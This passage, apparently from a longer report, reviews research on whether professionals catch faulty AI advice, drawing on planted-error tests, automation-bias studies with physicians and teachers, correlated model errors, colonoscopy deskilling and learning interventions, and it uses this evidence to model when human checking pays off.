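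A person's d′ is infinite if they catch every error or never reject correct advice, which often happens in short tests. The usual remedy is to add half a rejection to each count and one case to each total, so an engineer who rejects none of 30 correct answers gets a rate of 0.5/31, or 1.6%. The measure also ignores how serious each mistake is. Approving a weak beam can kill people, whereas rejecting a strong one usually wastes an afternoon, so the firm should report both rejection rates alongside d′.

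### How many errors to plant

Ten planted errors say little about any one engineer. If an engineer catches 6 of them, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10) ≈ 0.30,

or 30 percentage points either way. The engineer's true catch rate could be anything from about 30% to 90%. A formula better suited to small numbers (the Wilson interval) gives 31% to 83%. Even if the false override rate were known to be exactly 10%, d′ could then be anywhere from about 0.8 to 2.2, which covers both mediocre and very good checkers.

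The margin of error shrinks slowly, to 15 percentage points with 40 planted errors and about 10 with 100. With one planted error for every three correct answers, a reviewer would have to check 400 beams for 100 errors, and few firms would ask anyone to do that.

Measuring the group is much easier than measuring one engineer. Twenty engineers with ten errors each give 200 results, and the formula puts the margin at about 7 points. The real margin is wider if everyone sees the same ten errors, because the result then depends heavily on which ten the firm chose. The firm would do better to write a correct and a wrong version of the advice for every beam and show each engineer only one. Different engineers then see different errors, and a difficult beam counts equally towards both rates. The firm could use the result to decide whether its checking works, but not to decide which engineer to promote.

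### Physicians who received faulty suggestions

Several research teams have run tests like this with doctors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial published in NEJM AI in 2026, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. They were free to consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. Half had the original suggestions, and the other half had suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

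*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of these errors. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that worsened during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. The AI suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which is usually fatal, and cited an electrical test of her muscles that was not in her file. This is a good planted error because a physician could catch it either by recognising the symptoms or by looking for the test in her file.

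Three physicians who did not know which suggestions each participant had received scored the diagnostic reasoning in the participants' answers. The average score was 84.9% with the original suggestions and 73.3% with the faulty ones, an adjusted difference of 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the original suggestions and 76.1% with the faulty ones.

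These averages understate the effect of the errors, because half of the cases in the faulty group came with accurate advice. If the physicians in that group did as well as the others on those cases, they named the right disease in about 62% of the cases with planted errors.

But not all of that drop is harm from the faulty suggestions. Every physician had access to AI, so nobody knows how they would have done without it. Accurate suggestions may help physicians with cases they would otherwise get wrong, and physicians who lose that help will score lower even if the faulty suggestions don't mislead them. Bihorac adds that because everyone took the course, the trial can't show whether it helped. The trial does show that 20 hours of training did not fully protect them.

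An older experiment, by Jabbour and colleagues in 2023, did measure how clinicians performed alone. Bihorac reports that 457 clinicians in 13 American states assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. When they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI model, their accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below their unaided level. Showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used did little to help.

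Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 3,855 diagnostic decisions from 257 medical students and found that explanations of the AI's advice improved the decisions when the AI was right but worsened them when it was wrong. If a product explains its advice, an employer who tests staff with advice that has no explanations may therefore get a different catch rate from the one staff have when they use the product.

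### When patients' recoveries contradict the AI

Professionals often get evidence about the AI's reliability later, when they see how their cases turn out. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians learn from such evidence. They recruited 223 people online who said they worked as doctors, 105 for one experiment and 118 for another.

Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as having high sensitivity to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because in one experiment the drug worked equally well for both groups, and in the other it had no effect on either group. At the end, the physicians rated how effective the drug was for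 each group, from 0 to 100.

| | Useful drug, "highly sensitive" | Useful drug, "lowly sensitive" | Useless drug, "highly sensitive" | Useless drug, "lowly sensitive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Chance of recovery without it | 20% | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Share of patients who got the drug | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Average effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
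| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The physicians gave the drug far more often to patients labeled "highly sensitive" and thought it worked better for them. They therefore withheld the useful drug from 44% of the "lowly sensitive" patients. They were right to give it to "highly sensitive" patients, because it worked for everyone, but many apparently did so in the false belief that these patients responded especially well.

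The physicians' own treatment choices made this mistake easy. On the average figures, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would have recovered, compared with 48% of the others, only because more of the "highly sensitive" patients got the drug. A physician who only noticed which patients got better would have concluded that the AI was right. To find the error, physicians had to compare treated and untreated patients within each group, but the average physician left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

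That excuse is weaker for the useless drug. Patients recovered equally often with and without it, so the physicians' choices could not create a difference in recovery rates. The average physician also left about 19 of the 30 "lowly sensitive" patients untreated, enough to notice that most of them recovered anyway. The physicians still rated the drug 47 for that group. Those who treated more patients tended to rate it higher, which fits an earlier finding that people credit a treatment when they often see it followed by recovery.

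Vinas and colleagues expected physicians who liked AI, or who found this system reliable, to follow its labels more closely. They measured both attitudes in the experiment with the useful drug, and neither predicted how the physicians treated patients. So an employer can't assume that a survey about trust in AI will identify the people who need watching.

The experiments were artificial in ways that probably made the AI more influential. The physicians knew nothing about each patient except the label, and nobody told them whether the system had been validated. In a real hospital, it is often sensible for doctors to trust a well-tested classification over their experience with a few dozen of their own patients, and their training encourages this. The physicians in the experiments, however, failed to revise their view of a drug they had been told was unproven.

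Other professions can have even less evidence to learn from. A bank that refuses every applicant its AI rates as risky never finds out which of them would have repaid. Its analysts could review thousands of outcomes without seeing one that contradicts the AI.

### Why physicians in a skin-disease study seemed to resist

A larger study appears to show the opposite. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin diseases from photographs. Each physician saw 12 cases and could name up to three diseases for each. The AI was right in about four out of five cases. Some physicians saw only its answer and how confident it was, while others also saw a heat map, similar images or a written explanation from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images.

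Correct AI advice made the physicians much more accurate, and wrong advice made almost no difference. In a separate task, 623 lay people had to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Their accuracy fell by 14.6 points when the AI gave only a wrong answer and by 21.1 points when it added a written explanation. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, lead author Xuhai Xu suggests that the groups differed because clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, whereas lay people use the explanation to form an opinion.

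The figures support this less well than they seem to. Without AI, the physicians' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time, so the diagnosis they had in mind was usually wrong and their accuracy could not drop much. The accuracy of lay people who were right about 70% of the time could drop much more. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with a different wrong one from the AI would have followed bad advice completely, but her accuracy would not have changed.

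The physicians were also reluctant to follow good advice. With AI, their first choice was right about 33% of the time, although the AI was right about 80% of the time. They must have ranked another diagnosis first in more than half of the cases where the AI was right. Counting all three diagnoses, their accuracy rose from 16.1% to about 60%, so they often seem to have added the AI's answer to their list but kept their own at the top. People who treat advice this way will rarely follow a wrong answer, but will also fail to use many right ones.

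To test whether expertise made the difference, Xu and colleagues gave the same task to 320 medical students. The share who were "deferential", meaning they were right only when the AI was right, was slightly larger among the students than among the physicians. This is some evidence that experience helps, but the definition has the same weakness, because someone who rejects the AI's wrong answer and then gives another wrong answer still counts as deferential. Physicians who know little about skin disease will therefore often count as deferential even if they ignore the AI, which may also be why the deferential physicians scored so much lower without it.

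It also matters whether physicians make their own diagnosis before or after seeing the AI's. Half of the physicians made theirs first. Among those who saw the AI's answer first, along with a written explanation, the share of deferential physicians was 19 points higher. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's university department, describes this as a weak point in the physicians' resistance. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, by contrast, the physicians could look at the AI's suggestions before forming their own view.

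So the skin-disease study does not cancel out the other results. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, physicians with accurate advice got the first diagnosis right 90.5% of the time, so wrong advice could lower their accuracy a great deal. Experience may well protect people on tasks they are good at, but the mammography results suggest this protection can take a long time to develop. Sánchez reports that even moderately experienced radiologists fell from 81.3% correct with good suggestions to 24.8% with bad ones, almost as large a drop as the beginners had.

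### Harsh errors and lenient ones

Whether people catch an error can depend on its direction. Goulas and colleagues showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work that had been wrongly graded 5 out of 10. Some saw work that deserved an 8, so the grade was too harsh, and others saw work that deserved a 2, so it was too lenient. The researchers told half the teachers that an AI had given the grade and the other half that a colleague had. Each teacher then graded the work themselves.

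A teacher who left a harsh grade of 5 unchanged would have been 3 points off. On average, teachers' final grades were 1.4 points from the correct grade when they thought the harsh grade came from a colleague, and 1.6 points when they thought it came from an AI. Goulas and colleagues report that this error was 22% larger for AI, based on a regression estimate of 0.30 points. The simple averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. For lenient grades, the supposed source made no significant difference.

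The AI label therefore mattered, but less than the wrong grade itself. Teachers corrected only about half of the harsh error even when they thought a colleague had made it. An employer could measure how much of a poor catch rate is due to AI by attributing some of the planted errors to a person, as this study did.

It is less clear why the teachers gave harsh AI grades more credit. Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of the effect to a belief that a strict AI was able and responsible. But on average the teachers rated the AI less favourably than a colleague, whether its grade was harsh or lenient, so a high opinion of it does not easily explain why they deferred to it more. Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, quotes Megalokonomou as saying that distrust "didn't make them more vigilant". Younger teachers, those with postgraduate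 degrees and those confident with technology deferred most to harsh AI grades, according to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*.

A similar pattern appeared when 228 experienced evaluators judged nearly 50 entries to an innovation competition at MIT. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a technology consultancy's summary of the research, reports that evaluators who saw the AI's verdicts agreed with them about 75% of the time. Evaluators who never saw the verdicts agreed with them 54% of the time, so seeing them raised agreement by about 21 percentage points.

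When the AI gave only a verdict to pass or reject an entry, the evaluators' judgments moved closer to those of a four-person expert panel. Adding a written explanation removed this benefit. When the AI explained why entries should fail, the evaluators became more willing to reject them, including ones the panel considered promising. Nobody knew which ideas would eventually succeed, so some of these rejections may have been good judgments that the panel did not share.

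Both experiments suggest that people may find it easier to go along with an AI that is too strict. The engineering firm should therefore plant both kinds of error, marking some weak beams as strong enough and some strong ones as too weak, and report a separate catch rate for each. If its engineers nearly always caught one kind of error and missed the other, a single average could hide it.

### What a missed error proves

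If engineers miss most of the planted errors, the firm's checks are not working, and the firm should stop relying on them. The engineers may still understand the work, but have been in a hurry or trusted the system so much that they never opened the drawing. The registration entry for Qazi and colleagues' trial, on a trial listing run by Veeva, mentions fatigue during long shifts and the feeling that someone else is responsible as possible reasons for accepting wrong advice.

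The teachers are the clearest example. Each saw a list marking every part of the student's answer as correct or incorrect, so working out the fair grade took only simple arithmetic. Teachers who left the wrong grade in place almost certainly knew how to correct it. Some may have cared little about a survey that earned a charity 50 cents, or thought it reasonable to compromise between the fair grade and the one the previous grader had given.

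To find out why someone missed an error, the firm can hide the AI's advice, return the file without a time limit, and ask: "If the AI had given no answer, what would you decide, and what in the file settles it?" It should do this before revealing the errors. It should also return a few cases where the advice was correct; otherwise the engineers will guess that they got every returned case wrong.

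For the library storeroom that the AI treated as an office, the answers might look like this:

| Answer to the follow-up question | What it suggests about the missed error |
|---|---|
| "Too weak. The drawing shows a storeroom, and books weigh far more than desks" | The engineer understands the case but did not check it properly |
| "Strong enough for an office" | The engineer has accepted the AI's false reason, or still hasn't read the drawing |
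| "Too weak, because the steel is the wrong grade", when the grade is fine | The engineer has a false reason of their own |
| "I can't tell without the system" | The engineer lacks the understanding to check this case, and knows it |

An engineer who remembers the AI's answer may repeat it. The firm can avoid this by waiting a few days or using a new beam with the same trap, such as one under a room full of filing cabinets.

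The question does not separate haste from trust, and asking people directly may not help much, since few will admit to either. The firm can vary the conditions instead. If a randomly chosen half of the engineers gets twice as long and catches many more errors than the other half, haste was probably a large part of the problem. If people catch more errors when they believe a junior colleague did the work, they probably trust the AI too much. Shorter lists of beams would reduce haste but might do little about excessive trust.

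The firm should ask the same question about the errors that people caught, because someone can reject bad advice and still reach a wrong answer. For example, a physician may reject the AI's incorrect diagnosis of ALS but then misdiagnose the patient with a stroke, so the patient still gets the wrong treatment. Raters should therefore record separately whether the physician rejected the advice, whether her own answer was right, and whether her reason was sound.

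When there are only two possible answers, anyone who rejects the wrong one gets the right one, whatever their reason. The engineer who blames the steel would have received full credit for catching the error if he had thought of that explanation during the test. He would have prevented the use of a dangerous beam, but the replacement he orders, in a better grade of steel, might still be too weak to hold the books.

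## Estimating the harm when nobody checks the reasoning

An engineering firm that has tested its staff with planted errors knows roughly how often they catch the AI's mistakes. It can use that figure to estimate what it loses when nobody checks.

Suppose the firm has two kinds of engineer. Followers accept everything the AI recommends. Checkers correct 60% of its errors but also override 5% of its correct advice. Each beam is either strong enough or too weak, so the earlier formula for a two-way choice gives the engineers' scores.

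| AI accuracy | Follower's score | Checker's score | Checker's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 98.0 | 94.3 | −3.7 |
| 94% | 94.0 | 92.9 | −1.1 |
| 90% | 90.0 | 91.5 | +1.5 |
| 80% | 80.0 | 88.0 | +8.0 |
| 70% | 70.0 | 84.5 | +14.5 |

Each point of accuracy the AI loses adds 0.65 points to the checker's lead. The AI's accuracy might drop from 90% to 70% if the firm starts designing timber buildings, which the system has rarely seen, or if the building code changes.

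Before the drop, the firm could hardly tell the two kinds of engineer apart. If a follower and a checker each assess 100 different beams, the follower gets the higher score about three times in ten by luck. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, the firm would need about 5,800 beams from each. After the drop, 130 from each would be enough. The firm would also need to know the correct answers, but most buildings never carry the load that would expose a weak beam.

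A system can also be much worse from the start than its users think. Sánchez describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals adopted before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Staff had used it routinely without noticing, because a doctor sees one alert at a time and can't work out an error rate from that.

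### When checking does not pay

With these rates, the checker beats the follower only while the AI is right less than 92.3% of the time. The threshold may be much lower for real experts. At the rates Dratsch and colleagues found in their mammography experiment, the AI would have to be right less than 72% of the time for very experienced radiologists to do better than someone who copied it. Radiologists can reasonably disagree about a grade, so some of the answers counted as errors in this figure may have been defensible.

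The model also assumes that the checker is as good in the new setting as in the old one. An engineer who knows as little about timber as the AI does might correct only 20% of its errors and override 15% of its correct advice. If the AI is right 70% of the time, she would score 65.5, lower than the follower's 70.

If checking takes 10 minutes per beam, the firm spends about 11 hours on each extra correct answer when the AI is right 90% of the time, but just over an hour when it is right 70% of the time.

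But some errors do more harm than others. When the AI is 98% accurate, the checker corrects 1.2 errors in every 100 beams and introduces 4.9. Her checking still reduces the total harm if the errors she corrects are more than about four times as harmful as the ones she introduces. That might be true if she mostly corrects errors that would have let weak beams through, and the errors she introduces are mostly rejections of strong ones.

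A firm can also treat checking as insurance. Suppose the AI is right on 94% of ordinary beams and 70% of unusual ones. Checking lowers accuracy by 1.1 percentage points on the ordinary beams and raises it by 14.5 on the unusual ones, so it improves overall accuracy if more than about 7% of the firm's beams are unusual.

The model counts only wrong decisions by one person at a time. Unchecked reasoning can also cause harm that individual scores don't measure.

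### When many experts follow the same system

Organisations often ask for a second opinion on important decisions. If both engineers follow the same AI, the second opinion adds nothing, because they are wrong about the same beams. When the AI is right 90% of the time, three followers who vote on each beam are still right 90% of the time. Three checkers who vote are right 95.8% of the time if they make their mistakes independently. A lead of 1.5 percentage points between individuals therefore becomes a lead of nearly 6 points between panels.

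Economists and computer scientists call this problem algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces it to work by Kleinberg and Raghavan in 2021. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each organisation yet leave society worse off than less accurate but independent evaluators would, because everyone who uses the rule fails together.

Buying a second AI product to check the first helps less than it would if the two made errors independently. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. The correlations between pairs of models were 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that their errors rose and fell exactly together. Some of this may be because the models had seen certain answers in their training data. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that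 more capable models make more similar mistakes, so a second product may help even less as the products improve.

*Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) cites a result by Kohli, who had nine AI models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. Together, the models provided only about as much information as two independent judges. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated 14 AI advisers, each right 70% of the time, to estimate how often they would all be wrong at once. This would happen about once in 20 million questions if their errors were independent, but about once in 66 if their errors were moderately correlated (0.5). In those cases, a user would see all 14 advisers agree on the wrong answer.

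Whether models agree too much is harder to determine. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that many models get the same questions wrong partly because those questions are hard, and that how much agreement to expect depends on which models and questions the researcher compares. This difficulty matters less to the engineering firm, which only needs to know whether its second opinion is wrong about the same beams as its first.

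Experts also share mistakes without AI, and good advice can reduce them. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) scored how many errors participants in a cancer-diagnosis experiment had in common. The average score was 47.1 without AI and 25.7 when they had AI during the task. A majority vote was right 70.5% of the time without AI and 82.6% with it. This is probably because people with AI made fewer mistakes of any kind. An average over all cases can't isolate those where the AI was wrong, when people who follow its advice would be expected to make the same mistakes.

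Researchers have measured shared errors among AI systems fairly well. The claim that these errors are spreading through whole professions still rests mostly on argument, though Sánchez describes one audit that shows how far a single flaw could reach. Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial program that selects patients for extra care. The program used past spending to estimate illness, so it overlooked many Black patients, because the health system spends less on them than on equally ill white patients. In a simulation, replacing spending with a direct measure of illness raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. By industry estimates, programs of this type are applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

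### When other people reuse a false reason

A false reason can do harm long after the decision it supported. If a patient's notes describe a harmless shadow as a suspicious mass, a radiologist may compare next year's images with that description. Auditors often start from the previous year's working papers, and courts follow earlier judgments.

Ordinary error reviews won't find false reasons behind correct answers. In the earlier example, staff copied an AI that gave false reasons for 18 of its 90 correct answers. A manager who investigated all 10 wrong decisions would find none of those 18.

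Sánchez reports that experts reviewed GPT-4's "illness scripts" for 184 diseases, which are short accounts of who gets a disease, how it develops and what it looks like. The experts judged 56.0% good enough for teaching, 28.3% partly deficient and 15.8% inadequate. They caught the problems before any student used the scripts, so the review measured how often the scripts were faulty but not how many people learned faulty explanations from them.

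Two public cases from 2025 show what can happen when somebody questions the support for an expert's conclusions. In January, the federal judge in *Kohls v. Ellison*, a lawsuit over Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes, excluded written testimony by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies misinformation. Hancock had used GPT-4o while drafting, and his testimony cited two articles that do not exist. He stood by his conclusions, but the judge found that the false citations had destroyed his credibility.

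In October, the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to repay part of its fee for a review of an Australian welfare compliance system. A university researcher had found that the report contained invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, in which it disclosed that it had used GPT-4o. The government department said the recommendations had not changed.

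The conclusions in both cases may well have been right. But a false citation isn't quite the same as a false reason, and Hancock presumably understood his own field. The cases show that experts sometimes sign their names to supporting material they haven't checked, and that they can lose the case or the fee as a result, even if their answer is correct. We can infer little from these cases about how often this happens, because lawyers examine an opponent's evidence far more closely than anyone examines a typical patient's notes.

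Sánchez cites a September 2026 opinion article in which Sokol reports that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's National Health Service, has received its first claims that identify AI as a possible factor. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, has received referrals about misuse of AI. These allegations are at an early stage and could concern wrong advice, badly used software or false reasons.

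### When a good outcome confirms a wrong reason

People judge decisions partly by how they turned out, even when the result was due to luck. Psychologists call this outcome bias. In Baron and Hershey's classic 1988 experiments, students read about decisions such as a surgeon's choice to perform a risky heart operation. They rated the decision more favourably if the patient survived than if the patient died, although the surgeon had known the same things in both versions.

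Someone who works alone can still learn a good deal from outcomes about whether their reasons are sound. Suppose an engineer with sound reasons is right 90% of the time and one with false reasons is right 50% of the time. Ten correct answers in a row are about 350 times as likely from the first engineer as from the second, so a run of good results is strong evidence of sound reasons.

If both engineers follow an AI that is right 90% of the time, they are equally likely to give ten correct answers in a row. The engineer with false reasons sees good outcomes nine times out of ten, and outcome bias may lead her and her manager to take them as proof that she understands the work.

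This last step is an inference, because Baron and Hershey measured how people rate other people's decisions, not whether professionals become attached to reasons an AI gave them. The closest evidence is Vinas and colleagues' experiment, in which physicians kept believing meaningless AI labels after seeing whether 60 patients recovered.

Outcome data are more useful when they record more than whether a decision was right or wrong. For example, a pathology report gives a tumour's location as well as confirming its presence. A hospital that compares this location with the radiologist's description can find the recalls that were correct for the wrong reason.

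### Did endoscopists lose the skill to check?

The checker's advantage depends on a catch rate of 60%, which may fall if she stops practising. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. A doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, while the AI marks possible growths on the screen. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

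*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 endoscopists, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. After that, the centres used AI on some days and not on others. The researchers used past records to compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the change, to give the doctors time to get used to the system.

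| | Before AI arrived | After, with AI off | After, with AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' sex and age.

What Budzyń and colleagues found has several possible explanations other than AI eroding skill, some of which they raise themselves. Many people still took the result as proof of that erosion. In *Is AI ruining our skills?*, Lenharo (2026) reports that 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses in an American survey worry about losing skills through over-reliance on AI.

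The most serious problem is that the work changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests that tired or hurried doctors may have found less. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for American gastroenterologists, considers this omission important and doubts that the statistical adjustment removed every difference between the patients.

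The last column of the table supports these doubts. Even with AI on, the doctors found adenomas less often than before AI was introduced, although this difference was not significant after adjustment. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%. It seems more plausible that something else had lowered everyone's results than that the Polish doctors had lost so much skill in three months that the AI could not make up for it.

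The fall was also uneven. It was largest at the centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, and an unusually high rate tends to drop even if nothing else changes. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors, but only from 25.2% to 22.4% among the fourteen men. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so the ones they no longer found seem to have been mostly the less dangerous kind.

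Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost a skill. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose one in three months, and suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits instead. In a published letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose "skill reallocation", in which doctors who are used to the AI's marks may spend less effort scanning each image and more on exposing the whole bowel lining or deciding what to do about a growth. They argue that this is unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses rather than settle the question.

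A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
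|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were 0.93 times those in the first (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), compared with 0.69 in the Polish study. A fall as large as the Polish one therefore looks unlikely in Norway, although a smaller one remains possible and the two studies counted different things. The inexperienced doctors were gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

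A difference in design may explain the results. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days and with it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once the AI is gone. If so, it is more like a habit of waiting for the AI's marks than forgetting what an adenoma looks like. The habit would still be a problem for a hospital, because the AI will miss some growths while it is in use.

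A third study, by Okumura and colleagues in Japan, followed endoscopists for three years and found that their unaided detection rate did not fall. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the study, notes that doctors found larger adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often without AI than with it. They found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate without AI. The letter suggests that the AI's marks may draw attention to trivial growths. If so, the adenoma detection rate could stay high while doctors miss the growths that matter most.

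Lasting skill loss is more plausible when people have relied on automation for longer. Qazinform's *AI tools may weaken professional skills over time, studies suggest* mentions accountants who had relied on automated software for more than a decade. When the software was removed, many had forgotten how to do certain routine tasks.

One study of doctors who use AI measured a fall in their unaided performance but did not establish the cause, and two later studies did not find a fall. An organisation can still estimate the effect of a loss that size. If the checker's catch rate fell by the same proportion as the detection rate in the Polish study, from 60% to about 47%, her lead would shrink from 1.5 points to 0.2 with an AI that is right 90% of the time, and from 14.5 to 10.7 with one that is right 70% of the time. Her employer would probably not notice the first change, and would discover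 the second only when it needed her to catch the AI's errors.

### Ranking an organisation's tasks

No organisation can test everyone's understanding of everything, so it has to decide where to start. The model suggests a rough estimate of the harm from having followers instead of checkers:

expected harm = chance of a change × cases before anyone notices × 0.145 × cost of one error.

The chance of a change is the probability that something will cut the AI's accuracy from 90% to 70% this year, and 0.145 is the checker's lead after the drop. The number of cases before anyone notices is a better measure than a vague "detectability" score, because a mistake found the next morning affects far fewer cases than one found ten years later.

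A law firm might fill in the figures like this:

| Task | Chance of a change this year | Cases before anyone notices | Cost of one error | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting documents by client | 20% | 20 | £50 | £29 |
| Calculating court deadlines | 10% | 5 | £20,000 | £1,450 |
| Drafting wills | 5% | 1,000 | £10,000 | £72,500 |
| Reviewing employment contracts | 30% | 400 | £5,000 | £87,000 |

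A missed court deadline is the most expensive error in the table, but the task ranks low because the court or the other side points it out almost immediately. The law on wills rarely changes, but an error in a will may stay hidden until the client dies, and by then the firm could have repeated it a thousand times.

These figures are guesses, so the firm should check whether reasonable changes to them would alter the ranking. Wills rank above employment contracts if the chance of a change is more than 6% instead of 5%, so those two are effectively tied. The estimated harm from court deadlines would have to be about 50 times larger to match either. The firm can therefore be fairly confident about which two tasks to test first, but much less confident about the amounts in pounds.

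The estimate should be higher when experts share a system or reuse its reasons. If every lawyer in the firm uses the same program, they are unlikely to notice a mistake by comparing answers, so it affects more cases before anyone finds it. If the firm saves its contract reviews as templates, one false reason can spread to many clients, and the estimate for that error should include the harm to all those clients.

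The formula's multiplication works badly for disasters because a very small chance of a change can produce a low estimate even when the harm would be severe. An engineering firm could, for example, find that a footbridge ranks below its routine floor beams. Where a single error could kill people, the firm should test its engineers' understanding regardless of the result.

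## Changing how experts work so that they keep understanding

An organisation whose staff follow the AI without understanding its answers can change how they work with it. Researchers have tried hiding the AI's recommendation, rewriting its explanations, making people answer first, giving warnings instead of answers, and paying people to think for themselves. They tested most of these changes on lay people or students. Several experiments measured only how well people used the AI's advice, which reveals little about what they would understand without it.

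### Giving an explanation without a recommendation

*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) tested whether people learn from an AI while it helps them. Lay people looked at two meals and chose the one with more fat, protein, fibre or carbohydrate. Each question depended on one fact, such as avocados being high in fat. Every fact came up three times with different meals, once before any help, once with help and once afterwards. The simulated AI was always right, although the researchers told participants that it sometimes made mistakes.

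The AI gave a different kind of help in each of three experiments:

- In the first, it recommended a meal and stated the fact behind its choice.
- In the second, people chose a meal, then saw the AI's recommendation and the fact, and could change their answer.
- In the third, the AI stated the fact but recommended nothing.

For other facts, the same people answered without AI. They then learned whether they were right and, in some cases, also the fact behind the right answer. The table shows improvement as a share of the largest possible gain, so a rise from 60% to 80% correct counts as 50%.

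| | Improvement while the AI helped | Learned from the AI | Learned from "Correct" or "Not quite" | Learned from feedback with the fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and fact (251 people) | 34.1% | 20.6% | 18.9% | 32.5% |
| Own answer first, then both (268 people) | 39.1% | 12.1% | 15.7% | 35.4% |
| Fact only (221 people) | 42.2% | 34.2% | 13.8% | 32.0% |

All three kinds of help improved people's choices. But in the first two experiments, people learned no more from the AI than from a bare "Correct" or "Not quite", even though the AI told them the fact they needed. When the AI gave them only that fact, they learned more than twice as much as from the bare feedback.

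Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people given a recommendation don't need to think about the explanation, while people given only the fact must work out which meal it favours. They took the idea from research on navigation aids. People who saw their position on a map without direction arrows found their way as well as people with arrows, and learned more about the route.

The comparison between the first and third experiments is indirect, because no single experiment tested both kinds of help. The first used mostly volunteers and the third mostly paid workers, but this difference is less of a concern because a repeat of the third experiment with volunteers reached the same conclusions. Arrows on the screen also pointed to the fact in the third experiment and to the recommended meal in the others, so people in the third may simply have noticed the fact more. They learned it within minutes,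 and nobody tested them again later.

Later evidence fits this only partly. In Spitzer and colleagues' architecture experiment, lay people learned no more when correct explanations accompanied correct advice, but they learned a good deal from the advice alone. They may have done so because the advice covered the same three styles repeatedly, whereas the AI helped with each nutrition fact only once.

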